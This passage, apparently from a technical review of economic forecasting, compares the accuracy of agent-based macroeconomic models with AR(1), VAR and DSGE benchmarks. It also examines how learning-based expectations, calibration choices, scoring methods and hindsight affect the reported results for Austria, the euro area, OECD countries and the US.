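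The model also has a financial accelerator, a feedback loop between borrowing and the value of firms' assets. Firms borrow to invest, using their assets as collateral. When asset values fall, firms can borrow less, so they invest less, and weaker demand lowers asset values further. Doubling the shock can more than double the damage, because a large fall in asset values pushes many firms to their borrowing limits at once, while a small one may affect few.

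Hommes and Poledna consider such nonlinear effects essential for predicting crises. Economists usually solve DSGE models with a linear approximation around a steady state, in which a shock twice as large has exactly twice the effect. Agent-based models are simulated, so they do not need this approximation.

### What the model knew about each crisis

Hommes and Poledna supplied the model with different amounts of information for each of the three crises, so each tested it differently. For the Great Recession, they first ran the model without any outside shock. They report in the working paper that a severe crisis arose within the model around the most intense phase of the recession, but that it was milder than the real one because the simulation lacked the global downturn. They then supplied the actual fall in exports, and the model reproduced both the depth of the recession and the slow recovery.

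The run without a shock is the more interesting result, but its value as a warning depends on how early it came. The euro-area recession began in 2008, and output fell fastest the following winter. Predicting the crisis is easier with a simulation that starts when firms' debts and order books already reflect a downturn than with one that starts in 2006. The working paper places the predicted crisis around the worst phase of the recession, while the published abstract refers to its onset, a difference of a few quarters that matters to a forecaster.

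It also matters how often the model predicts a crisis that never comes. A model with strong feedback loops produces deep recessions more easily, which helps in 2008 but could worsen its forecasts in other years. Hommes and Poledna claim that their out-of-sample forecasts outperform the benchmarks, which would make frequent false alarms less likely.

Hommes and Poledna report that the model explains why the euro area stayed weak for so long during the sovereign debt crisis. The expectation equation is important here because it lets agents take future austerity into account. Hommes and Poledna treat observed government consumption and exports as known in advance. With this information, the model can show how spending cuts may have prolonged the slump. Forecasters in 2010 did not know how large the cuts would be or how exports would develop.

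The model was given the most outside information for the COVID-19 period. Hommes and Poledna imposed a separate shock on each industry to represent the lockdowns, and the model then produced a deep recession and a swift recovery. To reproduce the rise in inflation that followed, they added shocks to export demand and import supply, and another for higher government spending. Supplying the lockdowns is reasonable because no economic model could have predicted the virus. But the exercise tests how a known shock spreads through the economy, and the modeller's estimates of the shocks determine much of the result.

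The Austrian study shows how different forecasting is during a crisis. In an article first submitted in November 2020, Poledna and colleagues simulated the effects of the Austrian lockdowns and found that the recovery could take several years, which was close to what Austria's main forecasting institutes expected at the time. The euro-area model reproduced a swift recovery, but its developers already knew that one had occurred.

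### Hindsight in the data and the design

Using revised statistics helped some of the Austrian models more than others. The AR(1) model needs only past GDP, which statistical offices publish within months. A real forecast with the base model in early 2010 would have had to use input-output tables for about 2005. The mix of inputs that industries use changes slowly, so the older tables might have reduced accuracy only slightly.

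The calibration may contain a more direct form of hindsight. Poledna and colleagues set tax rates, input proportions and the share of income that households spend to their values for the whole calendar year of the starting quarter. A forecast that begins in the first quarter of 2010 therefore uses ratios calculated partly from the next three quarters, which it is supposed to predict. GDP growth cannot be read directly from these ratios, and forecasts that start in the fourth quarter do not have this problem. Still, information about how much of their income households will spend could make the first few quarters of a forecast somewhat more accurate, and the AR(1) model has no comparable advantage.

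The choice of years matters at least as much. Between 2010 and 2019, Austria's economy weakened during the debt crisis but had no downturn as severe as those of 2009 and 2020. In such a decade, a forecast of roughly average growth is seldom far wrong. This favours an AR(1) model and leaves little for a complicated model to add. Poledna and colleagues cite research showing that DSGE models with financial frictions, meaning obstacles to borrowing and lending, forecast better than those without them during financial distress, but worse in tranquil periods. A ranking of models from a calm decade may therefore not hold in a crisis.

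The euro-area forecasts cover harder years, but the model's developers designed it knowing what had happened in them. They describe how the 2008 crisis exposed features missing from existing models, including financial frictions and agents that differ from one another, and then built a model with those features. The forecasts can be out of sample for the coefficients, which the program estimates only from earlier data, but not for the design, which nobody had in 2007. The next recession would be a fairer test of the design.

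In all three contests, the developers of the agent-based model also chose and ran the rivals. This can favour their model even without bad faith, because they know it best, notice and fix its odd behaviour, and may spend less time on the rivals. The Austrian team followed the procedure of Smets and Wouters, who had compared their model with both ordinary and Bayesian VAR models. A Bayesian VAR model pulls uncertain coefficients towards simple values, which reduces the problem of estimating too many of them. The Austrian team left it out and kept the unconstrained VAR model, which was the weakest rival at longer horizons.

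Other choices count in the team's favour. It included the VECM even though that model beat the base model. Katrin Rabitsch, who had co-developed the Austrian DSGE model and so had a stake in it, became a co-author of the published article. When the DSGE model forecast the Euribor badly, the researchers tried an alternative interest-rate series in it but found no improvement. Poledna and colleagues have put their data, code and simulation results in a public archive, so others can repeat the contest. Outsiders have since extended the approach. For example, *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti, 2025) applies it to Italy.

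### Why the scores cannot identify a rule

The three agent-based models differ too much for a comparison among them to show whether learned expectations or the Taylor rule produced these results.

| Model | Expectations | Interest rate responds to | Other main features | Reported GDP or overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | AR(1) rule | Euro-area inflation and growth | Millions of agents, 62 industries | Similar to AR(1), VAR and DSGE; higher errors than VECM |
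| Canada | One learned rule | Expected Canadian inflation and growth | Firm-level price and quantity rules | Competitive with VAR and ToTEM |
| Euro area | VAR model with outside variables | Expected euro-area conditions | Stock adjustment, financial accelerator | Better than VAR and DSGE |

The euro-area model has the richest expectations and the best reported result. The expectations may have improved its forecasts, but so may the new stock rule, the financial accelerator, or the economy's lower dependence on foreign trade. The result may also reflect the different comparison models and test years. Even if the richer expectations are responsible, the result doesn't support the AR(1) rule, which Hommes and Poledna replaced.

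Comparing the base model with the DSGE model does not isolate the effect of expectations either. The DSGE model has rational expectations, but it also has one type of good per region instead of 62 industries, lets firms substitute capital for labour, and gets its parameters by fitting thirteen time series.

The AR(1) model has no agents, so the base model's similar accuracy could mean that the simulation adds nothing. The two may also be similar because AR(1) equations supply the growth and trade forecasts inside the simulation, and the rest of the model passes these on to GDP with fairly small changes. Comparing the two models' errors quarter by quarter would help check this. If both models miss the same quarters in the same direction, most of the base model's accuracy probably comes from its time-series equations. If their errors differ, the simulation contributes something of its own,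 and the average of the two forecasts should be more accurate than either.

With so few forecasts, the contest also has practically no chance of detecting an effect as small as that of the Austrian Taylor rule. Even the 5.5 per cent difference between the base model and the AR(1) model has a p-value of 0.81.

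## The same tests repeated across many countries

One country provides too few forecasts to distinguish between models whose errors differ by a few per cent. Repeating the test in many countries helps, but neighbouring economies tend to rise and fall together, so each extra country adds less evidence than it would if they moved independently. Wiese and colleagues compared their own model with the base model in all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Meligrana and colleagues tested ModelGR, the version with growth-rate rules, in many EU countries.

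For GDP, the base model again did slightly worse than an AR(1) model. The model by Wiese and colleagues did much better than both, but they changed so much at once that it is hard to tell what caused the gain. Part of it probably comes from how they scored the forecasts.

### Thirty-eight countries and twenty starting quarters

Wiese and colleagues started forecasts in every quarter from 2013 through 2017, which gives 760 combinations of country and starting quarter. For each combination, they ran 1,000 simulations of up to three years. Their model has 18 industries, a housing market, several banks, and households with different incomes and wealth. Each simulated agent represents 1,000 real ones.

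To run the base model, they reduced the 62 industries in the Austrian team's public code to the same 18 and let each agent stand for 10,000. For each country outside the euro area, they made the Taylor rule respond to that country's own growth and inflation. The benchmark was an AR(1) model of growth rates.

The table shows the AR(1) model's RMSE for GDP in percentage points, and how the other errors compare with it. The new model has two rows because Wiese and colleagues calibrated it with two methods, neural posterior estimation (NPE) and neural ratio estimation (NRE).

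| | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) model | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Base model | 3% larger | 5% larger | 8% larger | 9% larger | 12% larger | 10% larger |
| New model, NPE | 41% smaller | 43% smaller | 38% smaller | 43% smaller | 63% smaller | 62% smaller |
| New model, NRE | 49% smaller | 48% smaller | 38% smaller | 44% smaller | 50% smaller | 50% smaller |

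Over three years, the base model's error is therefore about 1.2 points and the new model's is 0.4 or 0.55. These appear to be errors in quarterly growth, since errors in the level of GDP would keep accumulating, as they did in Austria. Each figure also covers every quarter up to the horizon, whereas the Austrian team scored only the last one.

The rise in the AR(1) model's error from 0.7 to 1.1 points may occur because Wiese and colleagues report medians, not because distant quarters are harder to predict. If every quarterly error came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the median RMSE would still rise from 0.74 for a single quarter to 1.07 for twelve, because a single error is often close to zero and the RMSE of twelve errors seldom is.

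The base model did better on some other variables. Its errors were 28 to 31 per cent smaller than the AR(1) model's for investment, but 12 to 22 per cent larger for household consumption. Its inflation errors were within 4 per cent of the AR(1) model's.

Wiese and colleagues report that their model beat the base model overall in 33 of 38 countries. If the two models were equally good and the countries independent, the probability of a result this lopsided would be about two in a million. The countries are not independent, since 27 of them are European and went through the same recovery, but correlation alone is unlikely to explain 33 wins. The overall count does not show which forecasts improved.

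### Bayes factors and individual countries

Wiese and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor for each country and starting quarter. It compares how probable the observed data were under each model before the model was fitted to them. A value of 10 means the data were ten times as probable under the new model as under the base model.

They report that about 65 per cent of the Bayes factors favour their new model, but their detailed count gives 478 out of 760, or 63 per cent. Of those 478, 332 exceed 100, which is "decisive" on the usual scale. The other 282 factors favour the base model. When they multiplied the factors across all countries, the product decisively favoured the new model in 17 of the 20 starting quarters. It favoured the base model in the other three, all in 2013.

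In some countries, the Bayes factors and the forecast errors point in opposite directions.

| Country | Model with the lower GDP error over three years | Bayes factors favouring the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | New model | 15 of 20 |
| France | Base model | 19 of 20 |
| Italy | Base model | 15 of 20 |
| Japan | Base model | 2 of 20 |
| Norway | New model | 0 of 20 |

The GDP errors in this comparison are for nominal growth, quarter by quarter. The Bayes factors use only the three-year averages of five series (real GDP, the price level, household consumption, government consumption and investment), so the timing of ups and downs doesn't affect them.

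They also treat uncertainty differently. If a model's simulations are all very similar, it assigns almost no probability to outcomes outside a narrow band, so a forecast can be close to the truth and still have a very poor Bayes factor. This may have happened with Norway, although Wiese and colleagues do not discuss it.

When Wiese and colleagues calculated the Bayes factors, they treated all values of the new model's free parameters as equally likely, including some at which the simulated economy collapses. This may have put the new model at a disadvantage, and they expect more sensible weights to produce more favourable results.

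The sizes of the country-level gains are hard to interpret. Wiese and colleagues report a 277 per cent improvement over the base model for Latvia, but no model can reduce another's error by more than 100 per cent. They may have divided by the AR(1) model's error instead of the base model's. It is clearer which model was more accurate. Over three years, the new model had the lower GDP error in 35 countries with one calibration and in 34 with the other.

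### Three rules that calibration switched off

The result most relevant to behavioural detail is that calibration switched off the three firm-level terms from CANVAS in every country. Each term has a switch, φ, that is either 0 or 1. Setting φ₁ to 1 multiplies a firm's expected demand by 1 plus its own growth forecast. The other two switches are in the price equation:

price(t) = price(t−1) × (1 + expected inflation) × (1 + φ₂·demand pull) × (1 + φ₃·cost push)

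Own growth and demand pull both measure the gap between what buyers wanted from the firm last quarter and what it had available to sell. As in CANVAS, a firm that had more demand than it could meet raises its price only if that price is low for its industry; otherwise it plans to produce more. Cost push is the gap between the firm's cost per unit and its price.

Suppose a firm had 1,000 units to sell, buyers wanted 1,020, and the sector is forecast to grow by 0.5 per cent. With the own-growth switch off, the firm expects demand for 1,025 units. With the switch on, it adds another 2 per cent and expects 1,046.

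A firm that charged €20 last quarter and expects inflation of 0.5 per cent charges €20.10 if demand pull and cost push are both off. If demand pull is on and buyers wanted 2 per cent more than the firm had, it charges €20.50. If instead cost push is on and the firm's unit cost has risen to €20.60, it charges €20.70. In this last case, last quarter's price cancels out of the formula, so the new price is the unit cost raised by expected inflation.

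For each of the eight combinations of switches, Wiese and colleagues drew a million settings of the model's other four calibrated parameters and estimated those parameters. They then kept the combination with the smallest error for nominal GDP growth between 1990 and early 2013. Both calibration methods led to the same choice.

Such a uniform result across 38 countries is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that these terms, in this form, made the model's GDP forecasts worse. But the form matters a lot, and there are reasons to doubt that the tests fairly assessed the idea behind the terms.

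The own-growth term counts the same information twice. The demand equation already starts from the 1,020 units that buyers wanted in the example, rather than the 1,000 that the firm had to sell, so a firm responds fully to its own customers even with the switch off. Turning the switch on makes the firm extrapolate, as if one excess of 2 per cent will be followed by another.

The printed formula for own growth may also contain an error. It divides demand by supply without subtracting 1, although the formula for demand pull includes that subtraction. This is probably a misprint. If the program contained the same error, the firm in the example would expect its demand to double to about 2,071 units, and any sensible calibration would turn the term off.

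The switches are also all-or-nothing, so a firm either ignores a rise in its costs or passes all of it on within a quarter. Real firms often pass on part of it, and a φ of 0.2 might have improved the forecasts where a φ of 1 made them worse. Wiese and colleagues do not report the errors of the seven rejected combinations, so readers cannot tell how much worse they performed.

Finally, the tests measured accuracy in forecasting GDP. Terms that govern prices might improve inflation forecasts even if they don't improve output forecasts, and a score based on nominal GDP would not show this because it combines prices and output.

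### The expectations that stayed in

All eight combinations kept the shared AR(1) forecasts and the Taylor rule. The calibration is therefore evidence against adding firm-level extrapolation to a learned common forecast, but not against the common forecast itself.

Expectations drive growth in this model, as in the base model. A useful test would therefore have to replace the common forecast with another source of growth, such as a constant rate equal to the country's historical average, and compare the errors.

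The result is also weak evidence about CANVAS, the Bank of Canada's model. Canada is one of the 38 countries, and all three switches ended up off there. But CANVAS embeds the terms in a different set of rules, and when the terms were switched on, its developers found the model competitive.

### Where the improvement came from

Jaraiz strips a model to its essentials to isolate what the input-output table contributes, whereas Wiese and colleagues add many features and calibrate the result. They report no scores for their model without calibration, without the housing market, or with the base model's production rules, so the contribution of each change is unknown. Some of their settings still make certain explanations less likely than others.

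The credit market is probably not the source. Banks in the new model check each borrower's debts and profits and set interest rates with a statistical model. But in these tests, Wiese and colleagues removed the direct effect of loan refusals on firms' purchases of materials and equipment by setting two parameters to zero. Lending can still affect the economy through interest payments, bankruptcies and household borrowing.

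Housing could have some effect on consumption, because landlords count rent as income and households' saving rates depend on their wealth and debts. The home-search parameters come from earlier work on the UK housing market, and Wiese and colleagues used the same values for countries as different as Japan and Chile. If housing were behind the improvement, it would have to improve forecasts in dozens of very different markets despite relying on UK parameters.

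Looser limits on production are a more likely explanation, and the one Wiese and colleagues stress. Five of their seven calibrated parameters concern production targets. In their account, firms in the base model lower their plans when short of resources, which holds back growth in the whole economy.

Suppose a firm expects demand for 1,005 units but has materials for 905. If it cuts its plan to 905, it also orders materials for only 905, and next quarter it is short again. For Austria, the estimated weight on materials is 0.03, so the firm plans for 1,002 units, orders materials for that many and soon catches up. The weight on labour is 0.53 and the weight on capital is 0.18.

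Calibration clearly matters. Neural posterior estimation and neural ratio estimation both start by running the model many times with randomly drawn parameters. In the first method, a neural network learns from these runs which parameters tend to produce which results. Given the real data, it returns a probability distribution over the parameters. In the second, the network learns to distinguish true pairs of parameters and results from mismatched ones, and a sampling procedure then uses its outputs to find plausible parameters.

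The two versions of the new model have the same structure and switches, and differ only in the values of the remaining parameters. Over two years, the error is 37 per cent of the AR(1) model's with one calibration and 50 per cent with the other. Modest changes in a few parameters can therefore alter the error by about a third, far more than the gap between the base model and the AR(1) model.

Wiese and colleagues fitted the parameters to the average growth rates of five series between 1990 and early 2013. This gives the simulated economy roughly the right trend, whereas the base model has no free parameters for adjusting its trend. But forecasts from an AR(1) model of growth also return to the historical average, so a correct trend cannot easily explain a gain of 40 to 60 per cent over that benchmark.

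The calibration data end where the test period begins, as they should. Wiese and colleagues chose to calibrate the seven parameters with the strongest positive effect on forecasting performance, but they don't state the years in which they measured that effect. If those years included the test period, the choice of parameters relied partly on hindsight.

### Foreign trade that follows the home economy

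A conditional forecast can look impressive because the model already has the most difficult numbers, as the Austrian contest demonstrated. The new model had no such help. Wiese and colleagues gave it no data on foreign trade after the starting quarter. Instead, trade grows in step with the home economy:

real imports offered(t) = initial imports × output index(t)

foreign spending on exports(t) = initial exports × output index(t) × price index(t)

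Both indices equal 1 at the start. If home output rises by 3 per cent and prices stay the same, foreigners want to buy 3 per cent more of the country's goods and offer to sell it 3 per cent more of their own.

The new model's treatment of trade is convenient for forecasting in calm years because it has no separate source of trade errors, which seem to have caused much of the base model's error in Austria. Foreign demand also no longer limits home firms when they expect to grow, because foreign buyers always buy the extra output. This makes growth expectations even more self-fulfilling than in the base model.

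In such a model, a recession can't spread from abroad. In early 2009, as world trade collapsed, the model would have predicted that a country's exports would keep pace with its own production. That weakness mattered little between 2013 and 2019, and the simpler trade rule may well account for part of the improvement.

### Scoring single simulations

The Austrian team averaged its simulations and scored the average. Wiese and colleagues scored each of the 1,000 simulations separately, took the median of their errors, and then took the median across countries and starting quarters. This matters because a single simulation contains random noise that averaging would remove.

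Suppose a model's average forecast misses actual quarterly growth by 0.6 points, in the sense of an RMSE. If each simulation also varies randomly around that average, the two errors combine as

error of one simulation = √(0.6² + noise²)

| Noise in each simulation (points) | Error of the averaged forecast | Typical error of one simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
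| 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.34 |

The averaged simulations of all five models give equally good forecasts, but the least noisy model scores 55 per cent better than the noisiest. The new model has little noise because it lacks the base model's random shocks to expectations, trade and government consumption.

The small scale of the base model probably made it even noisier. At a scale of 1 to 10,000, Austria's 600,000 firms become about 60, and Iceland's population becomes about 30 people. Economists who ran the base model for Austria and Italy at several scales found no effect on forecast accuracy, so a small simulation need not make the average forecast worse, though a single run with 60 firms may still be noisy. Some of the new model's largest gains were in small countries such as Latvia and Luxembourg, while the base model was more accurate in France, Italy and Japan. The link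 with country size is loose, however, because the new model also gained a great deal in the United States and South Korea.

Noise may also affect the comparison with the AR(1) model. Wiese and colleagues describe this benchmark as an iterated forecast, which normally has no random shocks. But they also describe its score as a median over 1,000 trajectories, which would all be identical without shocks.

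Government consumption can be used to check whether the benchmark had random shocks, because all the models forecast it with an AR(1) rule. In the base model, the rule has random shocks, and the error is within 2 per cent of the benchmark's. If the benchmark had no shocks, the base model's error should have been clearly larger. In the new model, the rule has no shocks, and the error is 37 to 75 per cent smaller than the benchmark's. Better housing or credit rules could hardly improve a forecast that depends mainly on past government consumption. Differences in how the models apply the rule may explain some of the results, but the pattern suggests that the benchmark had random shocks.

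If the AR(1) benchmark was a single simulation with random shocks, those shocks greatly increase its error. An AR(1) model estimated on data since 1990 has shocks that reflect the crisis of 2008 and 2009. Suppose these shocks are twice as large as the errors of a forecast without them in the calmer test years. The error of one simulation is then √5, or 2.24, times that of the forecast without shocks. Leaving out the shocks would cut the benchmark's error by 55 per cent, about as much as the gain that Wiese and colleagues report for their model.

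This calculation assumes a size for the shocks, so it cannot show that the gain is not real. It does mean that the 40 to 60 per cent figures are not comparable with the percentages from Austria. Averaging the 1,000 simulations before scoring them, and comparing the result with an AR(1) forecast without shocks, would show whether the gain is real. Wiese and colleagues plot averaged forecasts for Austria from 2015 to 2018, where their model predicted consumption well and every model failed on investment, but they give no table of errors for averaged forecasts.

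Medians are also little affected by rare, very large errors. A model that forecasts well from eleven starting quarters and terribly from nine still has a good median. The three-year forecasts that start in 2017 run into 2020, when the pandemic caused the deepest recession in decades, but they make up only a fifth of the total, so the scores describe performance in ordinary times.

### Growth-rate rules in the European Union

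The tests by Meligrana and colleagues are closer in design to the Austrian contest. The researchers use forecasts from 40 starting quarters, from the first quarter of 2010 to the last of 2019, and run Diebold-Mariano tests separately for each country. Their software can score forecasts of real GDP, inflation, household consumption, investment and the Euribor one to twelve quarters ahead. As an illustration, they publish a comparison of ModelGR with an AR model at four quarters ahead.

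The results vary widely. ModelGR was notably more accurate for investment in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but the AR model tended to be more competitive for real GDP and inflation in many economies. Meligrana and colleagues attribute extreme values, such as the one for consumption in Estonia, to large structural changes that no fixed set of rules can capture well.

In the OECD countries, the base model also beat the AR(1) model on investment and lost narrowly on GDP. It may have done better on investment because investment jumps from quarter to quarter, for instance when a large company buys aircraft or patents. An AR model carries part of each jump into its next forecast, whereas simulated firms order capital goods in line with planned output, which changes slowly.

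Meligrana and colleagues report the difference between the two RMSEs in points, not as a percentage. This makes gains for investment look larger than those for GDP, because investment is several times as volatile. In the OECD tests, the AR(1) model's one-year error was 4.3 points for investment and 1.0 for GDP, so a 10 per cent improvement would appear as 0.43 points for investment and 0.1 for GDP.

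Running many tests also produces some significant results by chance. Testing five variables in each of 20 countries would give 100 comparisons, and about ten would be significant at the 10 per cent level even if the models were equally accurate everywhere. A few isolated significant results for GDP would therefore mean little, but results that consistently favoured the same model would be more informative.

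Two practical details may have worsened ModelGR's scores. The programs that prepare the national data work reliably for 2015 to 2023, but Meligrana and colleagues warn that they are more likely to fail for earlier years because of missing data. Half of the starting quarters fall before 2015. The example script also runs only four simulations per quarter, compared with 500 in the Austrian study, and Meligrana and colleagues do not state whether the published comparison used more. Averaging four runs only halves the noise in a single run. If the noise in a single run is as large as the forecast error, the remaining half raises the RMSE by about 12 per cent, which is more than the usual gap between the base model and an AR(1) model.

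They also publish no scores comparing ModelGR with the base model, and no forecast scores at all for ModelCANVAS. The published results show that growth-rate rules often fail to beat an AR model on GDP, but not whether they do better or worse than the log-level rules they replaced. A user could easily make this comparison with the software by running the same script once with each model, on the same countries and quarters, and applying the Diebold-Mariano test to the two sets of errors.

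## Comparisons that change one rule at a time

A one-rule comparison avoids the main weakness of the forecast contests, because the two models it scores differ only in the rule being tested.

This design also needs far fewer forecasts to detect a difference in accuracy. The Diebold-Mariano test uses the difference between two squared errors, which varies much less if both versions tend to make similar errors in the same quarters. Suppose one model's RMSE is 5 per cent lower than another's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 1,150 independent forecasts for the average difference in squared errors to reach twice its standard error. If the correlation is 0.98, as it might be for two versions of one model, it takes about 70.

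Most of these comparisons come from DSGE models, where economists can replace rational expectations with learning and keep the other equations.

### Replacing rational expectations in a DSGE model

Hommes, Mavromatis and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral learning equilibria in New Keynesian models*, made the replacement in a slightly modified version of the Smets-Wouters model. With their estimates under rational expectations, the equation for consumption is roughly

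c(t) = 0.43·c(t−1) + 0.57·cᵉ(t+1) + effects of hours worked and the real interest rate + shock

Here c is the percentage by which consumption exceeds its trend, and cᵉ(t+1) is what people expect it to be next quarter. Under rational expectations, people work out cᵉ from the whole model and the current shocks, whereas under learning they use a simple rule. For example, if consumption was 1 per cent above trend last quarter and they assume an autocorrelation of 0.9, they expect it to be 0.9 per cent above trend this quarter and 0.81 per cent next quarter. Investment, wages, inflation and several other variables have similar equations.

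Economists normally re-estimate the whole model for each expectation rule, so the coefficients change even though the equations stay the same. In the study by Hommes and colleagues, the persistence of investment shocks fell from 0.80 under rational expectations to 0.44 with AR(1) rules, and the persistence of shocks to wage mark-ups fell from 0.84 to 0.30. The estimated cost of adjusting capital also fell by more than half.

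The share-price example used earlier to explain behavioural learning equilibria shows why. Suppose the price has an autocorrelation of 0.8. Under rational expectations, dividends must have an autocorrelation of 0.8 too. If traders forecast the price from its own past, dividends need an autocorrelation of only 0.37, because the traders' expectations supply the rest of the persistence. Both versions have the same correlation between consecutive prices, but the correlation between prices three periods apart is 0.51 under rational expectations and 0.37 with learning.

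Re-estimating the model's other coefficients for each rule makes the comparison fairer, since coefficients estimated under rational expectations would put learning at a disadvantage. The comparison then measures what a rule adds after the other coefficients have adjusted to it, so two quite different rules can produce similar forecasts.

### Real-time forecasts for the euro area

The comparison closest to the Austrian case comes from the European Central Bank. *DSGE model forecasting* (Warne, 2023) compares rational expectations with adaptive learning in the Galí, Smets and Wouters model, a relative of the Smets-Wouters model that also explains unemployment. It uses real-time vintages of euro-area data from 2001 to 2019 (the figures as they stood at each date, before later revisions), so it avoids one kind of hindsight present in the Austrian contest.

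The learning version fitted the data better in every vintage used for estimation and over the full sample. But the version with rational expectations typically predicted real GDP growth better, and it also did better when Warne scored growth and inflation together. For inflation alone, rational expectations did better in what Warne calls the "inner quarters" of the forecast horizon, and learning did better in the "outer quarters".

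Warne's scores account for how certain each forecast was. One of them is the log score, the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the outcome. Suppose two forecasters both expect growth of 0.4 per cent, one with a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the other with 0.6. If growth is 0.5 per cent, the more confident forecaster scores better, with a density of 1.76 against 0.66. If output falls by 0.4 per cent, the confident forecaster scores far worse, with a density of 0.0007 against 0.27. In either case, the two forecasts would have the same RMSE.

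### Five learning rules in one US model

Hommes and colleagues estimated their model on quarterly US data from 1966 to 2007, once with rational expectations and five times with simpler forecasting rules:

- **Fixed AR(1)**: a behavioural learning equilibrium, in which the coefficients match the economy's average and autocorrelation and stay fixed.
- **Learned AR(1)**: the same rule, but agents keep updating both coefficients.
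- **Learned AR(2)**: agents use the last two values of each variable.
- **Learned VAR(1)**: agents forecast several variables together from their last values.
- **Learned full rule**: agents know which variables and shocks matter under rational expectations and learn only the coefficients.

For the forecasts, Hommes and colleagues first estimated each model on data up to the end of 1986, then moved the estimation window forward one quarter at a time. The table shows the percentage by which each rule lowered the RMSE for GDP growth compared with rational expectations. Negative numbers mean that the rule did worse.

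| Expectation rule | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed AR(1) | −0.5 | −2.8 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| Learned AR(1) | 4.1 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| Learned AR(2) | −1.4 | −6.0 | −2.6 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Learned VAR(1) | −1.2 | −2.9 | 1.8 | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| Learned full rule | −3.6 | −5.5 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 2.4 |

The learned AR(1) rule is the closest to the one in the base model and the only one that beat rational expectations at all five horizons. This is the best evidence in these studies that such a rule can improve GDP forecasts. Updating the coefficients also seems to have helped. Compared with the fixed AR(1) rule, updating reduced the RMSE by about 4 to 7 per cent up to a year ahead and by 2 per cent at two years, but raised it by 1 per cent at three.

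The agents learn very slowly. The estimated updating speed is 0.006 a quarter, so an observation takes about 29 years to lose half its weight. This is close to the base model, where agents weight all past quarters equally.

The size of the gains is uncertain because Hommes and colleagues give no significance tests for them and the learned AR(1) rule is the most consistent of five alternatives. With roughly 84 quarters of forecasts, a 4 per cent gain one quarter ahead would be borderline significant even if the two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.98. The test years, 1987 to 2007, contain only two recessions, both mild, and end just before the Great Recession.

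Learning improves forecasts of the model's seven variables taken together at short horizons but worsens them at long ones, almost the opposite of the pattern for GDP. On the combined measure, the fixed AR(1) rule does 12 per cent better than rational expectations one quarter ahead and 17 per cent better after a year, but 7 per cent worse after three years. Inflation and interest rates account for most of the reversal. The rule's inflation errors are 34 per cent smaller after a year and 32 per cent larger after three.

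### Better fit and better forecasts

All five rules fit the US data better than rational expectations do. Hommes and colleagues measure fit by the marginal likelihood. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, which Wiese and colleagues also used. The Bayes factor for the fixed AR(1) rule over rational expectations is 10^6.87, or about 7.4 million. For the learned AR(1) rule, it is 10^9.30, or about 2 billion.

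These numbers are large because they build up over 168 quarters. A factor of 7.4 million means that the better model assigned each quarter's data about 10 per cent more probability on average. Cutting the typical error for one of the seven variables by 9 per cent would have the same effect, even if forecasts of the other six did not improve.

The marginal likelihood is also a product of one-quarter-ahead predictions, each using only the data up to the quarter before. It therefore depends on how well a model predicts next quarter's inflation, wages and interest rate, and does not directly measure how well it predicts GDP two years ahead. In the forecast test, the fixed AR(1) rule reduced one-quarter errors by 18 per cent for inflation and 23 per cent for the interest rate, but its errors for GDP growth were slightly larger. The full rule fitted the data about 50,000 times better than rational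 expectations, yet its one-quarter GDP errors were 3.6 per cent larger.

Hommes and colleagues suggest that the restrictions built into rational expectations are useful at longer horizons. Rational agents' forecasts are consistent with one another because they all come from the same model. Agents with a separate AR(1) rule for each variable may expect consumption and investment to grow faster than their forecast of hours worked would allow. Such inconsistencies may do little harm to next quarter's forecast but grow over three years.

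Learning has a much larger advantage when the data include people's stated expectations. Hommes and colleagues re-estimated all six versions with professional forecasters' predictions of next quarter's inflation as an eighth data series. The Bayes factors in favour of the simpler rules rose to between 10³⁵ and 10⁵⁴. Learning therefore describes forecasters' expectations far better than rational expectations do, but a separate test is needed to see whether it reduces GDP forecast errors.

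Rychalovska, Slobodyan and Wouters (2024), in *Survey Expectations, Adaptive Learning and Inflation Dynamics*, found that adding surveys of inflation expectations to a DSGE model improved its forecasts of inflation and other macroeconomic variables. Models with learning used the surveys more efficiently. Agents in the base model see no survey data, so it lacks this possible benefit of learning.

### Earlier studies and a three-region test

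Sergey Slobodyan and Raf Wouters had already shown that the kind of learning affects the results. In *Learning in an estimated medium-scale DSGE model* (2012), agents knew the correct structure of the economy and learned only its parameters, and the results were very similar to those under rational expectations. In *Learning in a Medium-Scale DSGE Model with Expectations Based on Small Forecasting Models* (2012), agents instead used small forecasting rules, and the model fitted the data better than with rational expectations.

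Much of the difference therefore seems to come from how little agents know, and less of it from updating. Hommes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about fit, since the fixed AR(1) rule achieves about three quarters of the improvement that the learned AR(1) rule does.

Milani and Rajbhandari (2012), in *Expectation Formation and Monetary DSGE Models*, compared a wider set of assumptions about expectations in a small monetary model: rational expectations, rational expectations with advance news of future shocks, learning, and expectations taken directly from surveys. Learning fitted the data best and rational expectations worst. Learning, news and surveys all improved the model's forecasts one step ahead, but rational expectations gave better forecasts at a year or more.

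That pattern matches the combined score in the US study by Hommes and colleagues, who say that Slobodyan and Wouters found the same pattern. It does not match that study's GDP results, where the gains came mostly after two and three years. Learning may help in the short run for inflation and interest rates but not for output.

Holtemöller and Schult (2018), in *Expectation Formation, Financial Frictions, and Forecasting Performance of Dynamic Stochastic General Equilibrium Models*, repeated the comparison in five versions of the Smets-Wouters model: one with sticky prices and wages, three with one or both of these removed, and one with a financial accelerator. They estimated each version with rational expectations and with learning, for the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. Their forecasts begin in late 2006, so they include the financial crisis, unlike the US test by Hommes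 and colleagues.

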